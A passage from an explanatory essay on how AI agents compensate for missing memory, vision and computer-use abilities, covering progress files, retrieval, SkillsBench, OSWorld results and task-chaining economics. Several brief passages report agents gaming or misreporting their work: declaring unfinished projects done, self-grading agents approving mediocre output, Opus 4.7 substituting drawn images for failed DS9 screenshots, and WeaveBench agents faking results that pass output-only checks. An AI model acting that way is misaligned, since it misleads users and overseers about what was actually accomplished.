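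Users can also find it hard to notice what a summary has left out. One developer (slhck.info, 2026) used compaction a lot at first, but could not easily see what the summary had kept, what it had dropped and which assumptions had survived. The developer now prefers to give a new agent an explicit document, which a person can read and correct before work starts again.

### One project over several sessions

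Progress files apply the same idea to projects that are too long for one session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares such a project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, where nobody remembers the previous shift.

In its main example, a user asks for a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Opus 4.5 could not build a good version from that request alone, even with compaction. It tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, it would sometimes start a new session, see that much of the site already worked, and declare the job finished.

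Anthropic's engineers changed the harness so that each session leaves a written record for the next:

1. In the first session, a special prompt has the agent prepare the project. It writes a script that sets up the working environment, a progress file, and a list of over 200 features that the website needs. Every feature starts out marked as failing. One entry is the "New Chat" button, with five steps for checking that it works. The agent also saves a first version in git, a program that records every change to the code.

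2. The second session starts with an empty window. The agent reads the progress file and the git history, and picks one failing feature, such as the button. It builds the button, tries it in a browser and marks it as passing. Then it saves the code and adds a note to the progress file.

3. The third session has no memory of the second, but the agent can see from the files that the button works and that some 200 features are still failing. It therefore has little reason to think that the job is finished, and it picks another feature.

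*Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of notes on Anthropic's posts, adds that the agent is allowed to change only whether each entry in the feature list is marked as passing. This makes it harder for a later session to delete a difficult feature.

The files work well partly because the agent can check them against the project. If the agent has wrongly noted that the button works, it will find out when it clicks the button. A note that a client seemed pleased last Tuesday is much harder to check.

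The evidence comes from a few projects that Anthropic's own engineers judged. In a later post, one of them had Opus 4.5 build a program for making video games, first on its own and then in a harness with separate agents for planning, building and testing. The game did not respond to the player in the first version. The second version cost more than 20 times as much, and its game worked, with some rough edges. But the harness changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the files that the agents wrote for one another.

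The engineers also needed less help from the harness as the models improved. With Sonnet 4.5, compaction was not enough, so they regularly cleared the context window and gave a new agent a handoff file. With Opus 4.5, they went back to one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, they also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the model still worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the general point that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date.

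The music program took about four hours and $124 to build. A testing agent found that its record button recorded nothing and that, at first, users couldn't drag clips. The model also couldn't hear the music, which made its feedback on the sound less useful. None of these faults looks like a memory failure, so better memory might have done little for this project.

### Search over past conversations

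An agent can read a whole progress file at the start of a session, but for several years of conversations, developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Mem0, a company that sells memory software, says that when its product is used with Anthropic's agents, it saves the relevant exchanges under the user's name at the end of each run. At the start of the next run, it finds the ones that seem most relevant and adds them to the prompt.

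Many search systems judge relevance by turning each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a is the list for the user's request and b is the list for a stored passage, a common measure of their similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when we treat them as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software then returns the passages with the highest values. This lets it find a note about a "physician" when the user asks about her "doctor".

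Retrieval can miss a useful note that doesn't resemble the request. When a user orders a cake, for example, the search may not find a note about her brother's nut allergy.

Mem0 lists other limits. Vague conversations produce poor notes, and the searches add a delay at the start and end of a run. The software also doesn't automatically resolve contradictions when a user's preferences change. If a user asked for short answers in March and detailed ones in June, a search could return both notes, and the developer has to decide how to handle the conflict.

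In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature called "dreaming" that tidies up stored notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and revises the memories. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), the aim is for agents to identify recurring mistakes and improve over time. Dreaming changes only the stored text. There seems to be little independent evidence so far on how well it works over months.

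### Written procedures

Developers also write procedures, which Anthropic calls Skills, to show an agent how to do a task well, since facts and project records do not. Each is a folder with a page of instructions and sometimes programs, templates or worked examples. A speaker at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, explained that an agent loads these folders in stages. It first sees only a short description of each procedure, then reads the instructions if it needs them, and opens the other files after that. A large collection therefore takes up little of the context window.

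Li, Liu and colleagues (*SkillsBench*, 2026) measured how much procedures help. They collected 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. Most would take a specialist one to four hours, and 28 would take longer. A program checked each result. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times without procedures and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs.

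The procedures had to cover a whole class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. Contributors took them from public collections or wrote them from their own experience. With these procedures, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. To compare systems that started from different levels, Li and colleagues also calculated

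g = (pass rate with procedures − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

which is the share of the remaining failures that the procedures removed. For Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the pass rate rose from 43.0% to 61.2%, so g is 18.2 / 57.0, or 32%.

The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think that procedures help most where a model's training covered little of the necessary know-how. In one task, procedures raised the average pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. In 13 of the 87 tasks, procedures lowered the pass rate, often because they prescribed a method that was too elaborate for the task or replaced a better one.

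Shorter guidance usually worked better. Tasks with compact instructions gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length instructions gained 21.5, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. Each group had different tasks, so the ones with long documentation may have been harder. Still, the result suggests that notes may become less useful if an agent adds to them after every session and never shortens them.

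Li and colleagues also tested whether models could write procedures for themselves. Three agents wrote their own before starting each task and then used only those. The last column of this table comes from subtraction:

| Model and harness | No procedures | Procedures curated by people | Procedures written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
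| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

All three agents did worse with procedures they had written themselves than with none. In some runs, the agent never found its procedures. In others, writing them took effort away from the task, or the agent followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

The agents wrote their procedures before they had tried the tasks, so this does not show that models can't learn from experience. A model that doesn't know how to process a certain kind of scientific data can't write good instructions for it, and neither can a person. A fairer test of learning would let the agent try the task, see the result and then revise its notes.

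The result was milder on an earlier version of the benchmark, where model-written procedures lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average (*SoK*, 2026). The two figures are hard to compare because the benchmark's makers have since removed some tasks, added others, and changed the instructions or procedures of some that remained (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026). Researchers have begun to test methods that let agents improve their own procedures, but three of these methods used 85, 86 and 87 tasks from different versions, so we can't rank them by their published scores.

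An agent that kept a procedure for everything it learned would eventually have to choose from a large collection. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 of the same tasks. Agents did best when the researchers told them to load the right procedures. They did substantially worse when they had to decide whether to use the procedures, and worse again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the procedures for a task, but their tests supplied only procedures meant for that task.

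### What text replaces well and badly

Notes and files work well for exact recall. They also work well for keeping track of a project's state, at least when the project is on a computer and the agent can check whether each part works.

Skill gained through practice is harder to capture in notes. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. No student will learn to play from the instructions, however good they become. A lot of office work is easier to put into words than playing the saxophone, as the gains on SkillsBench suggest. But those gains came from procedures that people had already worked out and written down, and an agent would have to do that part of the learning itself.

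Unwritten preferences are difficult for a similar reason. When Patel writes an essay with a language model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows the model the result, its suggestions for the next one are good. By the end of the session, the model has picked up some of his style, but it then loses all of it. He couldn't easily write that style down as a set of rules.

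But he could save the paragraphs he rewrote and show them to the model next time. Amodei points out that models learn from examples in the context window, and an example can convey a preference that a person can't describe. This should work for writing style. It should work less well for the hospital director's assistant, because she would have to save examples of which calls mattered, and many of them would make sense only to someone who knew the callers.

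As Anthropic puts it, whoever keeps the notes has to decide what to remember before knowing what comes next. A bookkeeper might notice that a supplier's invoices have started to arrive on a different day, but not see its significance until the supplier goes bankrupt. An agent that kept only a summary of the invoices would probably have lost the dates by then.

### Is continual learning necessary?

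Hendrycks and colleagues, like Khoja and Hiscott, expect workarounds to fail over weeks or months. The results so far don't refute this, because Anthropic's projects took hours and the tasks in SkillsBench start afresh each time. But their objection about cost applies mainly to long context windows. If an agent keeps its progress file to 2,000 words, reading it costs no more in the hundredth session than in the second. However, notes on a hundred sessions may not fit into 2,000 words, so the agent would have to keep dropping information it might need.

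Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and improve with practice, rather than because of raw intelligence. He says he has spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten and still hires people, because his editors get better and the models don't. In June 2025 he estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

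Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel about the importance of continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel himself has not changed his mind since. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay from August 2026, still doubts that AI systems can do whole jobs as well as people if they "just write Markdown files from session to session". (Markdown is a simple format for text files.)

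Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the 2025 essay that something other than learning on the job limits AI on most useful tasks. At the time, AI agents did worse at software engineering than people who had three hours for the work, and Greenblatt thought the agents were usually just confused or bad at acting on their own. He accepted that learning could be the limit on Patel's podcast tasks. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, as measured by METR's time horizons. If confusion limited agents more than memory did in 2025, it probably limits them less now, and memory could be the greater limit in some jobs.

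Amodei thinks AI can do most of what he expects of it without continual learning. In the February interview, he based this on two kinds of learning that models already do. During training, a model acquires skills and knowledge far broader than any one person's, and it keeps them. Within a session, it learns from what is in its context window, which he described as like human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and were certainly enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue.

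In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel (2025) notes that companies pay for special practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if AI were close to learning the way people do. That may be true, but customers don't need a model to have learned Excel at their office. Training in advance is a good substitute for learning on the job when millions of customers want the same skill, though it works poorly for knowledge about a single employer.

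Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* also presents the opposing case. Models need vastly more examples than people do, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. And if new employees take six months to become useful, a large enough context window might hold those six months of experience.

Amodei and Patel disagree mainly about coding. Amodei said that customers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company, and that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code. Patel answered that programmers are a special case, because the code serves as an external memory and few other jobs have anything like it. Amodei took this as support for his view, since if reading the code gives a model what a new employee would need six months to learn, the model has learned it from its context window.

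Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the replacements for memory work well when most of what a worker needs to know is already in files the agent can read. This fits METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, where much of the missing context was in the code. Jobs differ a great deal in how much of the knowledge behind them is written down, and nobody appears to have measured this for most office jobs.

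Even in coding, the size of the benefit is unclear. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI on code they knew well but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and estimated that coding models sped up its work by 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. Anthropic sells these models, so independent evidence would carry more weight.

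When Patel asked about an AI video editor that knew his tastes as well as someone who had worked for him for six months, Amodei described an agent that would look through old interviews and past edits, read what viewers had written online and ask the staff questions. He said this depended on how reliably models can use a computer. Their score on OSWorld, which tests this skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year, but he thought that was still not good enough. So for Amodei, computer use limited AI on this job more than memory did. Patel thought that even a model that used a computer perfectly would not replace his editor, because he could not help it improve over time.

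Their forecasts are surprisingly compatible. AI companies could earn trillions of dollars from work that doesn't require learning on the job, while Patel's editor kept her job because it requires that kind of learning. Amodei gave about even odds that AI would match such an editor within one to three years, and was at least 95% confident that it would within ten.

### Weight updates in late 2026

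To learn from a user's work in the strict sense, a system would have to train on it. In its simplest form, each step of training changes every weight w according to

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L measures the model's error on the new examples and η sets the size of the step. The new examples alone determine the change, so nothing in the formula protects what the model already knew. A model that trains for long on one firm's invoices may get worse at other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The developer would also have to store separate weights for each customer and repeat its safety tests as they changed. And a user can read a note and delete it if it is wrong, but she can't do that with a change spread over billions of numbers.

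As of October 2026, no widely used general assistant appears to update its weights as it works for a particular user. Anthropic's dreaming revises notes rather than weights, and GPT-6 Astra loses what it has learned when a run ends, as Forrester complained.

Some smaller companies offer something closer to learning on the job. In January, Datawizz (2026) announced a product that retrains specialised models on data from their use. For a customer-support model, for example, it can treat an employee's corrections as preferences and a reopened ticket as a sign of failure. The product tests each new model version before release to catch problems such as overfitting to recent requests. The company says "continuous" is a setting and the system is not always on, so this is more like frequent retraining than learning on the job. The announcement contains no measurements of how much the models improve.

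The start-up Engram goes further and advertises that its models are "always training". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Jessy Lin argues that models' usefulness is now limited more by their understanding of new and changing situations than by their raw intelligence. This is close to Patel's view, though Lin's company sells a solution to the problem.

Greenblatt suspected that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) with a little reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, would already handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had made it into an easy-to-use product. If so, engineering and demand could close part of the gap without the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott expect.

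He also identified two reasons such training works less well for models than for people. Models need more examples to learn the same thing, and they are worse at judging whether their own work is good. Anthropic's engineers saw the second problem in the agents that built their programs. An agent asked to judge its own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was mediocre, and a separate testing agent would at first find real faults and then talk itself into approving the work anyway. A system with this habit could learn its own mistakes if it trained on its own verdicts.

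Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, he had suggested that a model might even update its weights mid-session. Another reply to Patel's 2025 essay, from a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a more gradual route, in which developers train the model further on recent work every week, and eventually every day.

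## Using other abilities or redesigning the task

Notes and retrieval can partly make up for an AI system's missing memory. Other weak abilities have substitutes too, and people can sometimes change the task so that it no longer requires the weak ability.

### Text in place of pictures

The reasoning puzzles that Khoja and Hiscott describe are a simple case. Models do much better when they get the puzzles in words, because their strength in reading makes up for their weak vision.

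Khoja and Hiscott mention another sign that vision is the problem. An engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse, although people would hardly notice the difference. However, larger puzzles also give the models more to process, so the models may have struggled with the puzzles' length rather than their appearance.

The text version helps only if someone supplies the text. A person who writes the description does the visual work for the model and may also pick out the features that matter, which is part of solving the puzzle. If the model writes the description, it will probably repeat its own visual mistakes in the text. Using text takes the least work when the information already exists in that form, like the table of figures behind a chart.

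Some visual tasks are hard to convert to text. IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, measures whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible. The best models in October 2025 did only slightly better than chance. A written description precise enough to show that a ball had bounced too high would almost give away the answer.

### Code in place of clicks

Much of what appears on a computer screen also exists as text. A spreadsheet looks like a grid of cells, but its file contains the numbers themselves. An AI agent can therefore edit it by looking at screenshots and clicking on menus, as a person would, or by writing a short program that changes the file.

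The research institute Epoch AI examined how often this works in OSWorld, the test of computer use whose scores Amodei cited. One researcher classified all 361 tasks, and a second checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, commands and scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a few lines of code can do.

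OSWorld checks only the final state of the computer, so a model gets credit whether it writes code or uses the graphical interface. A higher score could therefore come from better programming rather than better use of the interface. It could also come from changes to the test, since its makers keep revising the instructions.

Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CoAct-1*, measured what each method contributes. Their system has one agent that writes code, one that clicks, and a third that divides the work between them. They ran it on OSWorld with each method alone and then with both:

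| Kind of task | Code only | Clicking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Web browsing, email and video | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Image editing and programming | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Several programs at once | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All tasks | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

The ability to click adds 50.7 points to a system that can do nothing else, but only 25.1 points to one that can already write code, raising its score from 35.7 to 60.8. Writing code therefore cuts the gain from clicking by about half. The remaining gain is still large, and it is largest for browsing and email, where code alone solves few tasks.

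These models date from 2025, and newer systems score higher. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), a model that mixes clicks and commands within the same task scored 79.5% on an updated version of OSWorld, second to Claude Opus 4.8.

Agents that use only code may also have caught up with agents that see the screen. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that never saw the screen performed about as well on OSWorld as one that saw it, using the same model and about half as many steps.

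*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares the two methods on 45 phone tasks. All three agents that used typed commands beat all three that used the screen. The researchers chose tasks that favour commands, so the results don't show how common the advantage is. They suspect the screen agents lost track of information across several apps because they saw only one screenshot at each step. If so, a weakness that looks like poor vision is partly a failure to remember information during the task.

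### Tasks that need both

Li, Zhou and colleagues also collected 114 tasks for which neither method is enough. In one example, an agent sees on a dashboard that a website has started returning errors, edits a settings file to fix it, and looks at the dashboard again to check. The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.7, next to results from two older tests with different agents:

| Test | Screen only | Code or other tools only | Both |
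|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-MCP | 40.1% | not given | 43.3% |
| MCPWorld | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| WeaveBench | 1.8% | 3.5% | 35.1% |

The second method is helpful but not essential on the older tests, whereas an agent with only one of the two methods fails almost every task on WeaveBench. This is partly because Li, Zhou and colleagues included only tasks that require both. Screenshots also filled the screen-only agents' context windows before they could finish.

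Whether two abilities are substitutes or complements therefore depends on the task. An agent can fill in a spreadsheet by writing code instead of clicking, but it needs both abilities to repair a website and check the result on a dashboard, so a single elasticity of substitution couldn't describe both jobs.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also make a weakest-link inference. They say that models with meaningful scores do worst in 3D modelling and graphic design, the two fields with the most screen work, and conclude that handling the screen is what limits performance. Their own results contradict this. GPT-5.5's best field was graphic design, at 40.0%, and Opus 4.7's worst was data analysis. When they classified 1,735 failed runs, fewer than 4% of the failures came from misreading the screen. Agents far more often stopped too early or faked part of the result.

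### The price of a substitute

A substitute can be better than the original in one respect and worse in another. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares agents that click on a screen with agents that use code, on 343 tasks that suit both methods. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the screen agent succeeded on 73.0% of tasks and took 622 seconds on average, while the code agent succeeded on 67.2% and took 141 seconds.

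At those rates, the screen agent would complete about 4 tasks correctly in an hour and the code agent about 17. A company that renames thousands of files and can easily spot mistakes would probably choose the code agent. If a failed attempt might delete a customer's records, the slower screen agent could be the better choice.

Code also makes an agent harder for users to supervise. They can follow clicks on a screen, but *ClawGUI* (2026) warns that they can't observe commands running in the background or step in. The paper's agent uses commands where a program supports them and clicks everywhere else.

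An agent may also use a substitute that its user would have rejected. In one WeaveBench task, Opus 4.7 had to open a picture of the sky in DS9, a program for astronomers, and take three screenshots. When DS9 failed to start, the agent drew the pictures with ordinary plotting software and saved them under the names of the missing screenshots. The drawings might have satisfied someone who only wanted to see the stars, but they would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether DS9 worked.

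### Slides made from code

A substitute can also hide how much a missing ability would be worth. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes how AI companies taught their models to make presentations. The models could not draw good slides but could program well, so they wrote code that built each slide. This worked, though Mollick found the slides a little dull.

In late 2025, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro let Google's NotebookLM draw every slide as a single picture. Mollick then asked for slides in styles he had not been getting from code, including a hand-drawn style and one based on 1980s punk.

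The importance of a missing ability depends on how what people can do with a substitute compares with what they could do with the ability itself. Someone who asked only whether AI could make a presentation would have concluded that weak image generation hardly mattered. Suppose a consultant makes 20 presentations a month, and better pictures make each one worth $10 more to her, or $200 in total. If she also starts to make 30 illustrated handouts that weren't worth the trouble before, at a profit of $20 each, the ability is worth another $600. An estimate based on her earlier work would miss the $600, because she wasn't making the handouts then.

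The old substitute still had the advantage of producing slides that people could edit. Mollick couldn't edit the new ones because each was a picture, although he expected Google to fix this soon. A team that corrects its figures until the last minute might have preferred the old, dull slides. His account is also only one person's experience, and it doesn't measure how many people began to make presentations they would not have made before.

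The same could be true of memory. Users who make do with notes may have little idea what they would ask of an assistant that learned from experience.

### Changing the surroundings

Substitution changes how the AI system does a task. Another approach, sometimes called environmental control, changes the surroundings so that a machine doesn't need the missing ability.

Supermarkets use barcodes to redesign the task of identifying products. A machine has difficulty recognising a tin of soup by its appearance, especially if the tin is dented or upside down, but it can easily read a pattern of black bars. Manufacturers therefore print a number on every tin as a barcode, which the till scans to look up the price without having to recognise the tin itself.

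Redesigning the task around barcodes requires thousands of manufacturers to print them, which they do because large shops insist on it. Loose vegetables have no barcode, so a cashier or customer still has to identify them.

Something similar happens when programmers add typed commands to software that people normally operate by clicking. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that used the screen with agents that typed commands on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same goals and checks for both. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent completed 48.2%, partly because the programs lacked some of the commands it needed. Adding the missing commands raised its success rate to 69.3%.

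Agents that use commands look weaker in the first pair of results. Much of that weakness came from their environment, and new commands removed it without improving the agents' vision. But the checks that graded the tasks also guided the choice of new commands, so the gain might be smaller on tasks that nobody had examined in advance.

To separate the effect of the surroundings from the effect of a better model, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran two models on their 114 tasks in four harnesses, with the same tools for using the screen in each:

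| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Codex CLI | 13.2% | 35.1% |

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed three times as many tasks in the company's own Claude Code as in OpenAI's Codex CLI, while GPT-5.5 did best in Codex CLI. For comparison, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw raised the pass rate from 22.8% to 33.3%. Changing the harness can therefore matter more than changing the model. But the best harness depends on the model, so we can't neatly separate their contributions.

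### Checking only at the end

An employer can also rearrange who does which step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses a job as a sequence of steps that must all be done. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to an AI system and check the result. If the AI does several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, the person checks only the last one.

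Let t be the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the final result once, and let q₁ to qₙ be the AI's chances of success at each step. If any step fails, the person has to start the chain again. The expected time for the whole chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Suppose an analyst writes a weekly sales report in three steps. The job is invented, but the numbers come from an example by Demirer and colleagues, treated here as minutes:

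| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with checking | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the figures | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Explain the odd ones | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Write the summary | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the analyst considers each step separately, she does the first two by hand and gives only the summary to the AI. That takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If she gives all three to the AI and checks only the summary, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The AI needs about four attempts on average, because it usually gets the explanations wrong, but she still saves about 20 minutes because she no longer spends 25 minutes on the figures.

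She is better than the AI at explaining odd figures, but it is cheaper to let the AI do it. If she took over that step again, she would have to look at the figures first, which would interrupt the AI's sequence of steps.

The arrangement also determines how much time a better AI would save. While she explains the odd figures by hand, an AI that is slightly better at explaining them saves her no time. Once that step is part of the chain, raising the AI's chance of success there from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the expected time from 15.6 to 11.7 minutes. In the chain, a given increase in the chance of success saves the most time at the weakest step. But cutting the checking time from 4 minutes to 3 would also bring the expected time down to 11.7 minutes, without any change in the AI's abilities.

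Small improvements in an ability can save no time until they add up. Suppose another analyst receives the figures ready-made and does only the last two steps. She should explain the odd figures by hand as long as the AI's chance of success is below about 0.43. Improving that chance from 0.3 to 0.42 saves her no time, while improving it to 0.6 would save her three minutes a report. A test that improved the ability only slightly would miss this saving.

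### What the chain assumes

The savings depend on three assumptions. The first is that the analyst can tell from the summary whether the earlier steps went well. WeaveBench suggests this can be difficult. An AI judge passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the tasks when it saw only the finished work, but on only 33.3% when it could also examine how the agent had done the work. Much of the difference came from faked results that looked fine in the finished work.

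The second assumption is that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If the AI misunderstands a discount code in the same way every time, the analyst could ask it forty times and never get a correct report.

The third is that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues say that chains would still save money if each added step required a little extra checking, as long as the checking cost less than doing the step separately. That seems right for a sales report but is less plausible for a legal contract, where a reader may have to trace each clause back to its source.

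### The order of the steps

Two jobs with the same steps can benefit differently from AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two easy steps and two hard ones. By hand, an easy step takes 8 minutes and a hard one takes 6. The AI takes 6 minutes per attempt at an easy step and succeeds 70% of the time. It takes 3.5 minutes per attempt at a hard step and succeeds 30% of the time.

If easy and hard steps alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes, because a single easy step would take 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, slightly longer than by hand. If the two easy steps are consecutive, the AI can do both in 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes. Doing the two hard steps by hand brings the total to 24.2 minutes.

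In the model, the order of the steps is fixed and the firm chooses only who does each one. A manager who can also change the order has another way to save time. Suppose handling a complaint has two easy steps, summarising the customer's letter and drafting a reply, and two hard ones, judging the damage from photographs and settling the refund. Drafting the reply right after the summary would put the easy steps together. But if the reply has to say how bad the damage is, nobody can write it before looking at the photographs.

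Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two collections of workflows. The first covers the tasks of 872 occupations in O\*NET, a database of American jobs. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers used a language model to order them. The second covers 525 business processes, such as procurement, in an order recorded by people who do the work. The researchers used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which steps people already use AI for.

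Runs of consecutive steps done with AI averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, but most runs were a single step. Among similar tasks, those just before or after a task that involved AI were also more likely to involve AI themselves. With controls for the type of occupation or activity, each such neighbour was associated with an increase of 4 to 6 percentage points.

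The results for whole workflows are mixed. In the business processes, people used AI for a smaller share of steps when the steps suited to it were more scattered. In the occupations, the researchers found no clear effect. They think the language model's ordering of the steps may be too inaccurate to reveal one.

Demirer and colleagues stress that these are associations. Neighbouring steps may both involve AI because the same person does both and likes using Claude. The data also don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps, so a run of AI steps need not be a chain in the model's sense. The evidence fits the theory but does not yet show that firms save time by checking only at the end.

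### When redesign fails

Redesign has a fixed cost. If a firm spends $20,000 to reorganise how it handles complaints and saves $5 on each one, it needs 4,000 complaints to break even. A large retailer might reach that in a week, while a village shop never would. Similarly, adding commands to a popular program is worthwhile because the programmer does the work once and millions of users can benefit.

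When a person and an AI system divide a job, someone also has to pass the work on, and whoever takes over needs to know what has happened so far and why. Demirer and colleagues include these handoffs in a second part of their model, which covers how firms divide work among people. In one example with three tasks, the cheapest division of the work costs 9 units if passing it on is free, and 18 if it takes time. The employer who has a person keep track of the clients and write a brief for the AI gains very little if each brief takes almost as long to write as the work itself.

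People who want to change the work also need the authority to do so. A bookkeeping firm can ask its own staff to save invoices in a standard format, but it can't make the tax office accept a different form. A freelance editor has even less control if every publisher sends manuscripts through its own website.

Redesigning the task may also lower the quality of the result. A hospital could have patients fill in the same form at every visit so that its AI receptionist doesn't need to remember them. The receptionist would make fewer mistakes, but the patients would do more work, and some would leave out something important.

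A drop-in remote worker can't rely on redesign, because by definition it takes over the job as it stands. It can still use other abilities, such as editing a spreadsheet with code instead of clicks, since the employer doesn't have to change anything. But if the company's old accounting program can't be controlled with code, the worker has to click. And if colleagues expect it to remember a decision from a meeting in March, it can't ask them to start writing everything down.

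The weakest-link inference is therefore stronger when the goal is a drop-in worker than when it is a useful product. The employer will not remove any of the job's demands, so a weak ability matters wherever the job requires it and the worker has no other ability to use instead.

Full replacement may also be a poor goal for many firms. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of making an AI system more accurate. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so moving from partial to full automation of a task can cost many times more than partial automation. The estimates cover tasks that computer vision could help with, such as visual inspection. For a single firm, automation was worth paying for in about 11% of these tasks, measured by wages, and most of the savings came from partial automation.

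That share rises a good deal if every firm with the same task can use one AI service, because the firms split the development cost. The estimates cover only computer vision. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues expect language models to follow the same pattern but have not measured it. If they are right, many firms will find it cheaper to reorganise work around an uneven AI system than to wait for one that can do the whole job.

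## When one missing step limits the whole

Some work fails completely if one part of it fails. In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger launched in record cold, which made its O-rings, the rubber seals between parts of the shuttle, brittle. They leaked, and the shuttle exploded even though almost everything else on it worked. The strongest support for weakest-link reasoning comes from a model of production that the economist Michael Kremer developed in 1993, partly because of this accident.

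### The O-ring model

In Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, as The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* explains, output is the product of the qualities of its components rather than their sum. For a job with n steps,

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q lies between 0 and 1. If q is the chance that a step goes right, and the steps fail independently, Y is the chance that the whole job goes right. Here is an invented job with ten steps:

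| Change | Quality of nine steps | Quality of the tenth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Perfect the nine good steps | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Improve the bad step | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Leave out the tenth step | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

In a ten-step process with one bad step, perfecting the other nine barely raises output, while improving the bad one nearly doubles it. If that step is missing, the quality of the others makes no difference.

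The model and Fourati's geometric mean both multiply scores, but the model has a firmer basis for doing so. A shuttle needs every seal to hold, and each step's score is its probability of success, so the scores are comparable across steps.

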